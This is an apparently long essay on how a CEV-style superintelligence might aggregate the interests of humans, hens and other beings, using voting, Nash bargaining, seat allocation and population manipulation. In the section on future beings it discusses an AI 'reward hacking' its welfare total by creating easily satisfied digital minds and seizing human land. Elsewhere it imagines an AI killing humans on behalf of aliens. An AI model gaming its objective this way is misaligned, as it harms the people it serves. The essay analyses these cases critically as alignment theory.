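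Animals with many offspring create another difficulty, since most of their young die far below the threshold. Kyllönen replies that each shortfall is small because simpler animals have lower thresholds. But if a black soldier fly's scale is 0.013 and its threshold is halfway up, a million flies that die with zero welfare have a total shortfall of 6,500, so small shortfalls can still give a strong reason to reduce the number of insects.

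### What impossibility theorems imply for an AI's rule

Each of these rules avoids one unwelcome conclusion by accepting another. The mere addition paradox shows why this is hard to escape. Suppose a ranking meets three conditions:

1. Adding lives worth living, without harming anyone, never makes a population worse.
2. Making everyone in a population equally well off, while also raising total welfare, makes it better.
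3. The ranking is transitive, so it never goes around in a circle.

The three steps in the hen table then lead to the repugnant conclusion. Critical-level, average and sufficiency views avoid it by rejecting the first condition. For example, a hen at 0.01 of its own scale has a life worth living, but on all three views, adding it to the 10 humans would make the outcome worse.

In 2000, Arrhenius published a stronger theorem, which replaces the first condition with weaker ones that even many critics of the total view accept. He proved that any welfare-based ranking that satisfies three modest conditions leads to at least one of three conclusions that most people reject. These are the repugnant conclusion, the sadistic conclusion, and the conclusion that an unequal population can be better than an equal one of the same size even though the equal one has higher total welfare.

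Spears and Budolfson (2018) argue that every leading theory, including the average view and person-affecting views, implies the very repugnant conclusion or something close to it. They extend the result to theories that leave some populations unranked or have circular rankings. They infer that avoiding such conclusions should not decide which theory people accept. Zuber and colleagues (2021) agree that an acceptable theory doesn't have to avoid the repugnant conclusion.

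The theorems mean that no formula an AI could use to rank every possible population will satisfy all of these conditions and avoid all of these conclusions. More research on hens can improve the estimate of *w*, but neither research nor superintelligence can remove a logical conflict. Under CEV, people whose extrapolated views were consistent would each have given up at least one of the conditions or accepted one of the conclusions. They might choose differently, and then the AI would still have to combine their views.

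A designer could limit these problems by restricting what the AI may do. The theorems cover all imaginable populations, and a rule might give acceptable results in every case the AI is allowed to bring about. For example, a ban on creating billions of new animals would prevent the AI from creating the mouse world. But the rules also give conflicting answers about ordinary decisions, such as whether a farm should keep 1,000 hens with welfare of 0.3 on their own scale or 5,000 hens at 0.07. If only the hens are counted, the larger flock has more total welfare, while the smaller one has a higher average and also ranks higher with a critical level of 0.02.

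## Voting and bargaining instead of adding

A designer who doesn't trust any estimate of *w* could give each being a share of influence over the AI instead of adding up welfare. People settle many conflicts this way. Voters don't have to prove that they care more than their neighbors do, and a buyer and a seller can agree on a price without comparing how happy it makes them. But the designer must still decide how much influence each being gets and what happens if the beings can't agree.

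### Ranked votes

The simplest voting rules use only each voter's ranking of the options. Suppose humans, hens and pigs have equal numbers of votes on how to use a field, and all members of a species rank the uses the same way.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | Crops | Meadow | Woodland |
| Hens | Meadow | Woodland | Crops |
| Pigs | Woodland | Crops | Meadow |

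Two of the three species prefer crops to meadow, two prefer meadow to woodland, and two prefer woodland to crops. Whatever the AI does with the field, a majority would prefer something else. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. Baum notes that the AI could look for a winner by considering how strongly each voter prefers one option to another. But it would then have to compare strength of feeling between individuals, and the designer chose voting to avoid that comparison.

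In 1951, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem goes beyond majority rule. Suppose a rule turns any combination of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking that never goes in a circle. Suppose also that the group prefers one option to another whenever everyone does, and that its ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two. The rule must then make one individual a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

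In the worked case, the 1,000 hens all agree and have 99% of the votes, so they would win every majority vote, however many options there were, and cycles can't arise. The hens together are a dictator in Arrow's sense, though no single hen is. They would win even if each hen gained only a thousandth of its scale and each human lost everything. If soil mites and springtails also had votes and agreed with each other, they would overrule the hens just as easily.

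### Delegates who trade votes

Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, proposed a parliament that protects minorities better. He designed it for a person who is unsure which moral theory is right. It works as follows:

1. Each theory sends delegates in proportion to its probability.
2. The delegates bargain for each other's support on various issues.
3. They vote in the belief that an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes.
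4. The parliament actually takes the option with the most votes.

Because of the false belief in step 3, a group with 51% of the seats thinks the other 49% might win, so it has a reason to offer them something instead of ignoring them. Bostrom gives the example of someone who assigns 90% probability to egoism and 10% to the total view. Their parliament would mostly choose selfish actions, but it might choose to donate some income to preventing human extinction, because the minority cares so much about that.

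Arbital suggests a similar parliament for CEV, in which the delegates represent individuals instead of theories. Under direct inclusion, hens would have delegates too. Suppose humans and hens each hold half the seats, and the AI has two decisions to make. The table shows how much each individual gains from each decision, on its own scale, if its side wins.

| | Each human's gain | Each hen's gain |
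|---|---|---|
| Design of the barn | 0.01 | 0.1 |
| Use of the other land | 0.5 | 0.01 |

If a coin toss settled each decision, a human would gain 0.255 on average and a hen 0.055. If the humans' delegates give up the barn in return for the land, each human gains 0.5 and each hen 0.1. Both sides do better than with the coin toss, and nobody has to compare a hen's gain with a human's.

The trade happens only if the delegates consider both decisions together. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) regard this as a serious problem, because there is no natural way to divide life into separate decisions. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) add that separate votes can produce cycles like Condorcet's, or a series of decisions that every delegate likes less than some other series. A single vote on everything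 would avoid these problems. It would be far too complicated for a person, but a superintelligence might manage it.

In the worked case, the delegates have only one decision and nothing to trade. With one delegate per individual, the parliament is certain to choose option A, although the delegates believe humans have a 1% chance of winning. That belief still gives humans some leverage if a compromise is available. Suppose option M would put humans at 0.65 and hens at 0.37. The hens' delegates expect 0.399 without a deal, so they would refuse M. If each species had half the seats, the delegates would expect 0.55 for humans and 0.35 for hens without a deal, so both sides would prefer M.

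### The Nash bargaining solution

The mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for such bargains in 1950. Each party has a disagreement point, *d*, which is the utility it gets if the talks fail. The version that Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use also allows for unequal influence. If *u* is a party's average utility under an agreement and *s* is its number of seats, the AI chooses the agreement with the highest value of

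(*u*<sub>1</sub> − *d*<sub>1</sub>)<sup>*s*<sub>1</sub></sup> × (*u*<sub>2</sub> − *d*<sub>2</sub>)<sup>*s*<sub>2</sub></sup> × …

and considers only agreements that leave nobody below their disagreement point.

Let the AI choose between F and A by lottery, with *p* as the chance of A, and let each individual's disagreement point be the option that is worse for it. That is A for the humans and F for the hens, and both happen to be at 0.3. A human's average gain over the disagreement point is then 0.5 × (1 − *p*), and a hen's is 0.1 × *p*. With one seat per individual, the product is

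(0.5 × (1 − *p*))<sup>10</sup> × (0.1 × *p*)<sup>1000</sup>

The 0.5 and 0.1 multiply the product by the same amount for every *p*, so they don't affect which *p* is best. The AI only has to maximize

(1 − *p*)<sup>10</sup> × *p*<sup>1000</sup>

which is highest when *p* is 1,000/1,010, or 0.990. Measuring the hens' gains in human units would multiply each of them by *w*, which drops out in the same way. The AI would therefore choose the same lottery whether a hen's scale was as long as a human's or a millionth as long.

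With one delegate per species, the product is (1 − *p*) × *p*, which is largest when *p* is 0.5. This is the coin toss that Arbital suggests for two people who want different kinds of juice.

The size of the stakes also has no effect. If each hen stood to gain only 0.0001, the chance of A would still be 0.990 with one seat per individual. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt prove that when two parties choose between two options from these disagreement points, the Nash solution is always a "random dictator" lottery, in which each party gets its preferred option with a probability equal to its share of the seats. With bargaining, the designer does not have to compare species, but the allocation of seats then determines the result.

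A third option can make the stakes matter again. Option M gives both species 70% of what they could gain. The Nash solution is to choose M with certainty as long as each species has between 30% and 70% of the seats. With one seat per individual, humans have only 1% of the seats, and the Nash solution is a lottery with a 3.3% chance of M and a 96.7% chance of A.

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, points out that any compromise that can't be improved for one party without harming another maximizes some weighted sum of utilities. An AI that chooses M therefore acts as if it were adding up welfare with *w* between about 0.021 and 0.117. This range comes from the choice of M, not from evidence about hens, so a slightly different compromise would change it even if the hens felt the same.

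The Nash solution also rates alternating between F and A every year the same as tossing a coin once and keeping the result forever, because each individual's average welfare is the same either way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like compromises would be just as happy with the coin toss. They tentatively prefer a form of adding.

### Giving seats to views about animals

A designer could give the seats in the parliament to views about animals rather than to the animals themselves. Newberry and Ord imagine Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. She gives 40% probability to the view that only human welfare matters, 30% to a view that includes vertebrates, 10% to one that includes all animals, and 20% to one that forbids eating pork. The largest party supports the pie, but most delegates strongly oppose it. The delegates for all animals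 also oppose the clams, and nobody minds the curry much, so Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to compromise on the curry.

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant, 2025) describes a rescue case, slightly altered here, in which a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mine shaft and 20 canaries in another. A rescuer can seal either shaft and save every animal inside it, or seal neither, in which case 5 giraffes and 11 canaries survive. The rescuer is undecided between Singer's view, on which a canary's life counts as much as a giraffe's, and Kagan's, on which it counts a quarter as much.

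| | Value on Singer's view | Value on Kagan's view | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 | 12.5 | 100 |
| Seal neither shaft | 16 | 7.75 | 11.9 | 124 |

Averaging the two views favors the canaries. If the disagreement point (the outcome if bargaining fails) is the death of every animal, the Nash bargaining solution is to seal neither shaft, because on each view that is nearly as good as the best option.

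Bargaining between views also limits how much the number of animals affects the outcome. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects feel nothing but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because there are so many. If she gave their sentience a 1% probability, their defenders would hold 1% of the seats in a parliament of views, no matter how many insects there were. The Nash solution can still let a party with very few seats win if the disagreement point is bad enough for its opponents.

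This approach also avoids the two-envelopes problem, because it doesn't need a unit that the rival views share. But if a designer thinks *w* is equally likely to be 0.33 or 0.0026, the parties disagree about F and A, and the Nash solution is a coin toss. This solution doesn't account for how much better or worse each option would be if either estimate were right.

### What happens without an agreement

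In bargaining between one person's moral theories, nobody can observe the disagreement point, which is the outcome if no agreement is reached, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat it as something the theorist chooses. Humans and hens do have a real disagreement point, in which humans go on deciding how hens live. Hens can't withhold their eggs or make threats to get better terms.

The table shows how the humans' fallback affects the chance of A in the worked case, if the hens' fallback stays at 0.3.

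| Humans' welfare without an agreement | Chance of A, one delegate per species | Chance of A, one per individual |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.990 |
| 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.594 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

If humans already have what F offers, any chance of A makes them worse off, so they refuse it. Giving the hens more seats doesn't help. The hens can gain only from changes that leave humans no worse off, such as an option that puts humans at 0.81 and hens at 0.4. A superintelligence might find many such options, but the hens' share of the benefits would depend on luck and human goodwill.

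Using each side's worst available option as its fallback avoids rewarding whoever has power now, but it means that adding a bad option can change the result. Suppose somebody designs a barn that leaves humans at 0.8 and hens at 0. Nobody prefers it to option F, but it lowers the hens' fallback from 0.3 to 0. With one delegate per species, the chance of A then falls from 0.5 to zero, because F now counts as a large gain for the hens over their fallback. For such cases, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest ignoring any option if another is better for one party and no worse for anyone else. In their example, a grant-maker receives a proposal to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals, and this proposal shouldn't affect the choice between the serious ones.

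### Delegates who would do great harm

In Bostrom's parliament, the delegates believe that votes settle the outcome by chance, so they expect a random dictator if they can't make a deal. Thomas Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, shows how this expectation gives enormous power to a few people who sincerely want others to suffer.

He imagines a small group of fanatics who think heretics deserve the worst punishment an AI can devise. Their delegates really will vote for that punishment unless the others offer them something better, so calling their bluff won't work. The heretics' delegates believe that even a few votes create a real chance of the worst outcome, so they accept a guaranteed lesser punishment, which can still be dreadful as long as something far worse is possible.

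Yudkowsky restates the problem with numbers on Arbital. Suppose that 1% of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. Under a random dictator, everyone else can expect

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would therefore be better off handing over the entire future in return for being left at zero. Yudkowsky accepts this as a "more-than-sufficient reason" to reject the random-dictator baseline. He adds that anyone who couldn't reliably spot the problem, perhaps including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV.

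He also notes that the troublemakers needn't be cruel. They may just want things that happen to be terrible for others, as humans often do in their dealings with animals. Suppose a cheaper cage would put humans at 0.81 and hens at −0.9. With one delegate per species, a random dictator would choose either that cage or option A, so a hen can expect −0.25. The Nash solution chooses F for certain, because F is a large improvement for the hens over −0.25. Without the cage, the Nash solution would have given A a chance of 0.5. Ignoring inferior options doesn't help, because humans prefer the cage, if only by 0.01.

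Cederborg proposes that the AI consider a wish about Steve only if the wish expresses concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI considering it. If hens had the same protection, a wish to see them suffer would not count. It is less clear whether wanting cheap eggs is a wish about hens. A fox's desire to eat a particular rabbit is surely a wish about the rabbit, so the AI would have to ignore it and find the fox something else to eat. Cederborg thinks the danger exists in any AI that does what a group wants, including every version of CEV, because no member has much control over which wishes about them the AI adopts.

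### How many seats each species gets

If each side's disagreement point is its worse option, the chance of A equals the hens' share of the seats. The table gives that share under several rules. The last column gives the share if the designer counts 500 brown hens and 500 white hens as separate groups.

| Seats in proportion to | Hens' share | Share after splitting the hens |
|---|---|---|
| Number of individuals | 99% | 99% |
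| Number of species or groups | 50% | 67% |
| Square root of each group's size | 91% | 93% |
| Total welfare range, if *w* is 0.332 | 97% | 97% |
| Total welfare range, if *w* is 0.0026 | 21% | 21% |
| Total stake, if *w* is 0.332 | 87% | 87% |
| Total stake, if *w* is 0.0026 | 5% | 5% |

The simplest rule is one seat per individual, which gives the most numerous animals almost all the seats. A good reason to reject this rule is that it gives a springtail the same influence as a human, however little the springtail feels. Disliking the winner is a poor reason. Baum makes this point about AIs that could outvote humans, comparing their exclusion with apartheid in South Africa, where a white minority denied the vote to the black majority.

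Giving each species one seat protects small populations, but the result depends on how biologists classify animals. Some treat the domestic chicken as a subspecies of the wild red junglefowl, in which case the two would share a seat. There are hundreds of thousands of named beetle species and only one living human species, so if beetles are sentient, this rule would give them a large majority over all mammals. Baum describes similar effects in human politics, where how officials draw districts can decide an election and each American state has two senators regardless of population.

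One compromise is to allocate seats by the square root of population. Kurz, Maaser and Napel (2015), in *On the democratic weights of nations*, ask how many votes each country's delegate should have if every citizen is to have equal influence. If citizens' preferences are independent of each other, the votes should be proportional to the square root of the country's population. If opinion divides along national lines, they should be much closer to proportional to the population itself. In the worked case, opinion divides entirely along species lines, so this argument for square roots does not apply. Square roots would also still give soil arthropods about 35,000 times as many seats as humans.

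A rule that is immune to splitting must give a group as many seats as its parts would get separately. The group's seats then grow in proportion to its numbers, unless its members count for less. A designer who wants to limit the power of large populations must therefore either accept results that depend arbitrarily on how the groups are drawn, or decide how much one animal counts compared with another. Allocating seats by welfare range does the second, which reintroduces *w*.

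Another possibility is to give each individual influence according to what it stands to gain or lose in a decision. Marc Fleurbaey and Harry Brighouse have defended this principle for humans. It prevents hens from outvoting humans on a matter that barely affects the hens. But stakes also have to be measured on a common scale. The hens' total stake is 100 × *w* and the humans' is 5, so under majority rule the hens win when *w* is above 0.05, which is the same result as adding up welfare.

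In *The All Affected Principle*, Angell and Huseby defend weighting votes by stakes but reject two variations. One, from Brighouse and Fleurbaey, adjusts each person's weight for how well off they are. If animals' welfare were measured in human units, this would give hens extra weight because their welfare scale is short, as the square-root rule for welfare does. The other, from Goodin and Tanasoca, gives everyone an equal budget of voting power to spread over the decisions that affect them. This resembles the trading in Bostrom's parliament and would give an ant the same budget as a human.

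### Seats held by human trustees

Hens can't sit in a real parliament, and no one currently represents them there. The RSPCA's *Where politics fails* describes animals as having "zero political standing, voice, or representation". Political philosophers have proposed several remedies that a designer could copy.

Alasdair Cochrane's *Sentientist Politics* (2018) calls for dedicated animal representatives, because legislators who also represent humans can't represent animals properly. The book's chapter *Sentientist Democracy* describes them as trustees who would bring animals' interests into debates about the public good, within a system of entrenched rights. According to Global Policy's *Book Review*, the trustees would speak for wild as well as domesticated animals, and each political community's power over a matter would depend on who is likely to be affected. A superintelligence could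 affect every animal on Earth, so its political community would have to include them all.

In *Zoopolis* (2011), Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka distinguish animals by their relationship to humans. Domesticated animals would be fellow citizens, and people would help them express what they want. Wild animals would belong to their own communities, which humans should mostly leave in charge of their territory. This would keep ants from outvoting hens, but it would leave wild animals with little help against hunger and disease.

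Having trustees doesn't settle how many seats hens should have. If trustees hold 10% of the seats, a human majority can ignore them under ordinary voting, while the Nash solution would give A a 10% chance in the worked case. Reserving half the seats for animals wouldn't help hens much if the trustees divided those seats by population, because trustees for mites and springtails would take nearly all of them.

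Rights could protect hens even when their trustees lose a vote. For example, a right to a life above neutral would rule out the cheaper cage before any bargaining began, so humans couldn't use that cage to worsen the hens' fallback. This right wouldn't settle the choice between F and A, because hens are above neutral under both.

### Acting only where volitions agree

CEV doesn't have to resolve every conflict, because the AI is meant to leave alone any matter on which volitions don't cohere. According to Arbital, if they cohere nowhere, the designers have probably extrapolated them badly. Leaving the matter alone works for most pizza toppings, but if the topping is chicken, letting the diners decide isn't neutral toward the chicken. In the worked case, hens that started under option F would stay there if the AI left the matter alone, just as they would in a bargain where humans could veto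 any change.

The worked case may not count as a disagreement, since 99% of the 1,010 individuals want A, a larger majority than on most political questions. But Yudkowsky also gives less weight to muddled wishes. If a hen's extrapolated volition depends heavily on how the AI enhances the hen, it may be far more muddled than a human's, and the ten humans' clearer wishes might prevail.

Beings with the same feelings can still have conflicting wishes. Almost every sentient being wants to avoid agony, but a fox and a rabbit each want this for themselves, and a hungry fox will try to eat the rabbit. They are more likely to share a wish to prevent a general catastrophe. An AI that turned the Earth into paperclips would frustrate nearly everyone's wishes, although animals whose lives contain mostly suffering might have less reason to object.

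An AI that acted only on agreement across species could still prevent such catastrophes and make changes that leave no one worse off. It would probably leave predation alone, along with any farming it couldn't replace with something people liked as much. Yudkowsky sets a lower standard for preventing something than for bringing it about, which might let the AI block a new kind of cage but not remove those already in use.

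Arbital expresses the hope that people who disagree about outcomes can at least agree on a procedure, as two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron can agree on how to measure it. This is easiest while nobody knows what the procedure will produce. In the worked case, everyone can predict what each seat rule would produce, so the hens' trustees would hold out for one seat per individual, and the humans would want one per species or fewer. To settle that dispute by bargaining, they would first need to agree on another set of seats and another disagreement point.

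## Populations that grow or are bred to change the result

If a rule gives more weight to larger groups, whoever controls the number of hens can control the outcome. With the neuron ratio of 0.0026, a hen's gain of 0.1 under option A is worth 0.00026 in human units. The 1,000 hens in the worked case gain 0.26 together, the humans lose 5, and option F wins. If someone enlarges the flock to 19,500, the hens' total gain rises to 5.07 and option A wins, although each human and each original hen stands to gain or lose the same amount as before.

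Killing hens has the opposite effect. With the trait-based estimate of 0.332, option A wins by 33 to 5, but if a farmer slaughtered 850 of the hens, the flock's gain would fall to 4.98 and option F would win.

Animal populations also change when nobody is trying to influence an AI. If insect farming grows as Rethink Priorities forecasts, the combined weight of farmed black soldier flies and mealworms will be 11 times as large by 2033, for purely commercial reasons. An AI that compared only one individual's claim with another's would be unaffected by such changes, but only because it ignored numbers entirely.

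### Three ways to count beings not yet born

A superintelligence's decisions will change who exists, so its designer needs a rule for future beings. Suppose the AI first decides whether to breed 19,000 more hens, at no cost, and then chooses between F and A.

One possibility is to count everyone the AI expects to exist after it acts. If the AI adds up their welfare, using the neuron ratio, it gets these totals:

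| | 1,000 hens | 20,000 hens |
|---|---|---|
| Option F | 8.78 | 23.6 |
| Option A | 4.04 | 23.8 |

The AI therefore breeds the hens and chooses option A. Compared with choosing option F and breeding no hens, the 1,010 existing individuals lose a total of 4.74, but the new hens' welfare outweighs this loss.

Other beings could raise the total with fewer resources than hens would need. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, point out that a programmer could give a digital mind a wish trivially easy to satisfy, such as a wish for at least fourteen stars to exist. If each such mind counted as much as a hen with the best possible life, a million of them would add 2,600 to the total, while the 10 humans can never add more than 10. At the next step, the AI could take the humans' land to make room for more computers. Moret calls this reward hacking, which means raising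 a score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Using average satisfaction instead wouldn't help, because perfectly satisfied minds raise the average too.

Moret proposes instead that the AI count only the beings that exist when it makes a decision, and update the extrapolation base after each action. At the first step, the base contains 10 humans and 1,000 hens. Their extrapolated volitions take into account that a flock of 20,000 would get option A. Under option A, the humans would lose a total of 5 and the present hens would gain a total of 0.26, so the AI doesn't breed more hens. If the extra eggs were worth 0.6 to each human, the present members would have a net gain of 1.26, and the AI would breed them. At the second step, all 20,000 hens would count, and option A would win.

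The designer could also fix the base on the day the AI starts. Only the original 1,000 hens would then count at the second step, so option F would win no matter how many more had hatched. Nobody could gain influence by breeding hens after the start date.

However, a fixed base treats short-lived animals differently from humans. If hens live for two years, after three years all the hens in the base are dead, while most of the humans are still alive. The original hens' wishes concerned their own lives, so they give the AI little guidance about the hens that replaced them. A base that once included every sentient being would then be almost the same as a human-only base. After a little more than a century, no living human would be in it either. Baum warns that giving standing only to the present generation could let it use up resources and leave later generations with the damage.

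### Whether existing members would prevent abuse

Moret argues that his rule prevents reward hacking because the extrapolated members understand how it works, and so "would know better" than to create vast numbers of easily satisfied minds that would then control the AI. The argument is convincing when all the present members would lose influence and get nothing in return. But the members with the most weight may sometimes gain from creating new members.

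Suppose the humans expect the flock to reach 20,000 for reasons they can't control. They could ask the AI to create 10 digital minds that want option F as much as they do. The minds would raise the total loss under option A from 5 to 10, so the hens would need a flock of about 38,500 to win. Creating the minds would spare the humans a loss of 5 and cause the present hens a loss of 0.26, so the AI would agree. The humans could repeat this whenever the flock grows. Better foresight wouldn't stop them, because they intend the result.

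Extrapolated humans wouldn't do this if they cared enough about hens. But Moret argued against a human-only base on the grounds that animals shouldn't have to depend on human concern, and under his rule, hens that haven't hatched depend on the concern of present members.

Moret accepts that, before any of the victims existed, the AI might begin something that would lead to astronomical suffering. He expects that it would almost certainly stop once the victims came into existence and entered the base. But the AI would still have to be able to help them, and it might not be if they had evolved from stray microbes on a distant planet.

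Creators could also design beings that don't object to their treatment. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) say that informed consent is not a reliable safeguard when someone has engineered it. They think people should avoid making minds that will probably suffer, even if those minds would be glad to exist. A poultry breeder might similarly produce hens that never look for a nest but still suffer from disease. An AI that went only by what the hens wanted could overlook some of that harm.

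### Hostile aliens and beings with enormous needs

In an online discussion of Moret's paper, a reader imagined a huge alien civilization whose members mildly dislike the existence of other species. They don't attack humans, because they cooperate poorly and none of them cares much. But an AI that included them in its base might kill humanity on their behalf. If each of 10 humans would lose 0.8 units by dying, and each alien would gain 0.00001 units from their deaths, the gains of just over 800,000 aliens would outweigh the humans' losses.

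Moret replied that the AI might find a way to satisfy both sides, and that nobody knows how likely such a conflict is. He added that conflicts between powerful agents are a problem for every ambitious proposal of this kind, including a human-only CEV. Another reader agreed that the danger comes from combining any group's values, rather than from including animals. Limited aggregation would protect the humans in this example, because each alien's claim is too small to be weighed against a death. Cederborg's proposal would also protect them, because it ignores wishes about others that those others wouldn't approve of.

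A second objection concerned "utility monsters", the philosopher Robert Nozick's term for beings that gain far more from any sacrifice than others lose by it. A reader granted that Moret's rule might stop the AI from creating such beings, but argued that the AI would still favor the interests of one it came across or one somebody else made. Moret referred the reader to his rule for future beings, which gives existing members control over what the AI creates but doesn't cover beings that come about in other ways. For a human-only base, the reader suggested letting people turn themselves into utility monsters but giving them only a normal person's weight.

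In the same discussion, one reader estimated that a human needs about 10 million times the resources of an ant, so an AI that gave each human much less than 10 million times an ant's weight would have reason to replace humans with ants. This is a stronger objection to counting expected beings than to Moret's rule, under which the AI would breed more ants only if present members wanted them. Ants presumably want food and safety rather than more ants. Still, the ants already alive could outweigh humans in a dispute over land.

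Moret answered that ants might want something quite different after extrapolation, and that the AI would let humans die out only if it could find no outcome that respected more volitions. He thought this unlikely but not impossible, and said the comments had made him less confident that Sentientist CEV would be the right choice overall.

### Manipulating who exists

Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, surveys how people could influence an AI that follows a population's combined values. He defines manipulation broadly, as any action that changes those combined values to suit the person taking it, so it can be good, as when campaigners won women the vote.

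Some manipulation happens during design. Baum notes that many rules for standing, measurement and aggregation are ethically defensible, so designers could work out which one gives the result they want and then defend it on ethical grounds. In the worked case, an egg company could choose neuron counts and an animal charity trait-based estimates, and both could cite serious research.

People could also manipulate the result by changing the population after the designers have settled the rules. If the AI counts the preferences of everyone alive, a person could bias it by killing those who disagree. Baum imagines one country spending its resources on AI and another on weapons. The first builds an AI that gives standing to all living humans, and the second then kills the first country's people. Less extreme methods include paying some groups to have more children or sterilizing others. As examples,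 he cites Israel's fertility policy, which he says aims partly to maintain a Jewish majority, and the forced sterilization of minorities and other groups in many countries.

Baum argues that Indigenous peoples would make up a much larger share of humanity if not for genocide, and that they tend to place more value on nonhumans and future generations. Past genocide may therefore also reduce the weight animals get, even if the AI extrapolates only human preferences.

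Baum offers three tests for judging a manipulation: whether society's existing decision process, such as its laws, permits it; whether it makes the rules for standing, measurement and aggregation better or worse; and whether an independent ethical theory condemns it. Murdering opponents usually breaks the law, but it doesn't violate a rule that gives standing only to the living. Slaughtering hens is legal almost everywhere. A farmer who killed 850 hens to change an AI's decision could therefore pass the first two tests, and only an independent ethical theory could show that the killing was wrong.

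It is also hard to say what the population would be without manipulation. Nearly every farmed hen exists because someone chose to breed it. Tomasik doubts that a CEV would detect attempts to rig the population and cancel their effects, because it would also have to undo so many earlier influences, including natural selection, which removed sickly people and left healthy ones overrepresented.

### Minds that anyone can copy

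Breeding 19,000 hens takes space, feed and time, while copying software can take seconds. Baum reports Yampolskiy's warning that if AIs had standing, their copies could easily outnumber every biological population. Bacteria are also numerous, but AIs could be both hugely numerous and at least as intelligent as humans. A designer might then have to either deny the AIs a vote or let them outvote everyone else. In *Artificial intelligence safety engineering*, Yampolskiy opposes giving machines any rights, and Baum reports his view that people shouldn't build machines that deserve them. Not building them would avoid this dilemma, but it wouldn't help with hens that already exist.

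Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that turns resources into well-being far more efficiently than a human does. Digital minds might do this by needing few resources, running fast or having more intense pleasures. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, an AI that maximized welfare would give the energy to the digital minds.

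The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper seems to confuse one being outweighing humans with a large group outweighing them. The difference affects which safeguards work. A limit on copying would not stop a single being with enormous needs from outweighing humans, and a billion copies could still outweigh them even if each individual's weight were limited.

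### Remedies and their cost to animals born later

A designer who used a base date to prevent breeding for influence would need to choose one that had already passed, because people who knew the date in advance could breed hens before it. But broilers live only weeks, so a date even a few months in the past would exclude nearly every broiler now alive.

The designer could instead fix a group's total weight on the base date and divide it among the group's living members. In the worked case, the hens' gain would stay at 0.26 whether there were 1,000 hens or 20,000, and killing most of the flock wouldn't reduce it. But each hen in the larger flock would count only a twentieth as much, so the AI would treat a disease that made all 20,000 hens ill as no worse than one that made all 1,000 in the smaller flock equally ill.

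Shulman and Bostrom suggest a similar rule for people who duplicate themselves: they might have to share their voting power with the copies. It is less clear who should give up influence when an animal is born. If parents had to share theirs, each tadpole from a frog that laid 1,000 eggs would get about a thousandth of a frog's voting weight, even though frogs don't breed to gain influence. If farmers had to share instead, they would lose influence by breeding hens, but 19,000 hens would have to divide a single farmer's vote.

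Bostrom and Shulman say that once people can mass-produce minds to support any cause, society must either change the principle of one person, one vote or regulate the production of minds. They would allow limits on the political power of illegal copies, to discourage people from making them. Such limits also penalize the copies for a decision they had no part in, as similar limits would penalize a hen bred illegally.

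Capping births avoids giving later animals less weight. Shulman and Bostrom mention reproduction quotas, and bonds that require prospective parents to first set aside enough money for their offspring's needs. A bond could protect hens as well as limit their number, if farmers had to pay for good living conditions in advance. But a wealthy campaigner could still afford to breed enough hens to change the result. A quota would prevent that, but whoever set it might be deciding the outcome. On the neuron scale, for example, a limit of 19,000 hens guarantees option F, while a limit of 20,000 allows option A. Enforcing a quota on wild animals would also mean controlling their fertility.

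Another remedy is to require existing members to consent to new ones. A reader of Tomasik's essay worried that someone could dominate a CEV by cloning themselves faster than others did. Another replied that the population before the race began could have the CEV ban cloning or give clones less weight. It is too late to do this before the growth begins for farmed animals, because people have already bred tens of billions of them. Later animals would also need the consent of those whose influence they would reduce. In the worked case, the humans would have a reason to veto any flock large enough to win.

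Baum suggests combining social choice with a separate ethical standard, such as total happiness, to prevent very bad outcomes. Total happiness changes with the size of the population, but a guarantee to each individual doesn't. If the AI had to keep every hen's life above neutral, a hen would have the same protection in a flock of 1,000 or 20,000, regardless of when it hatched or why it was bred.
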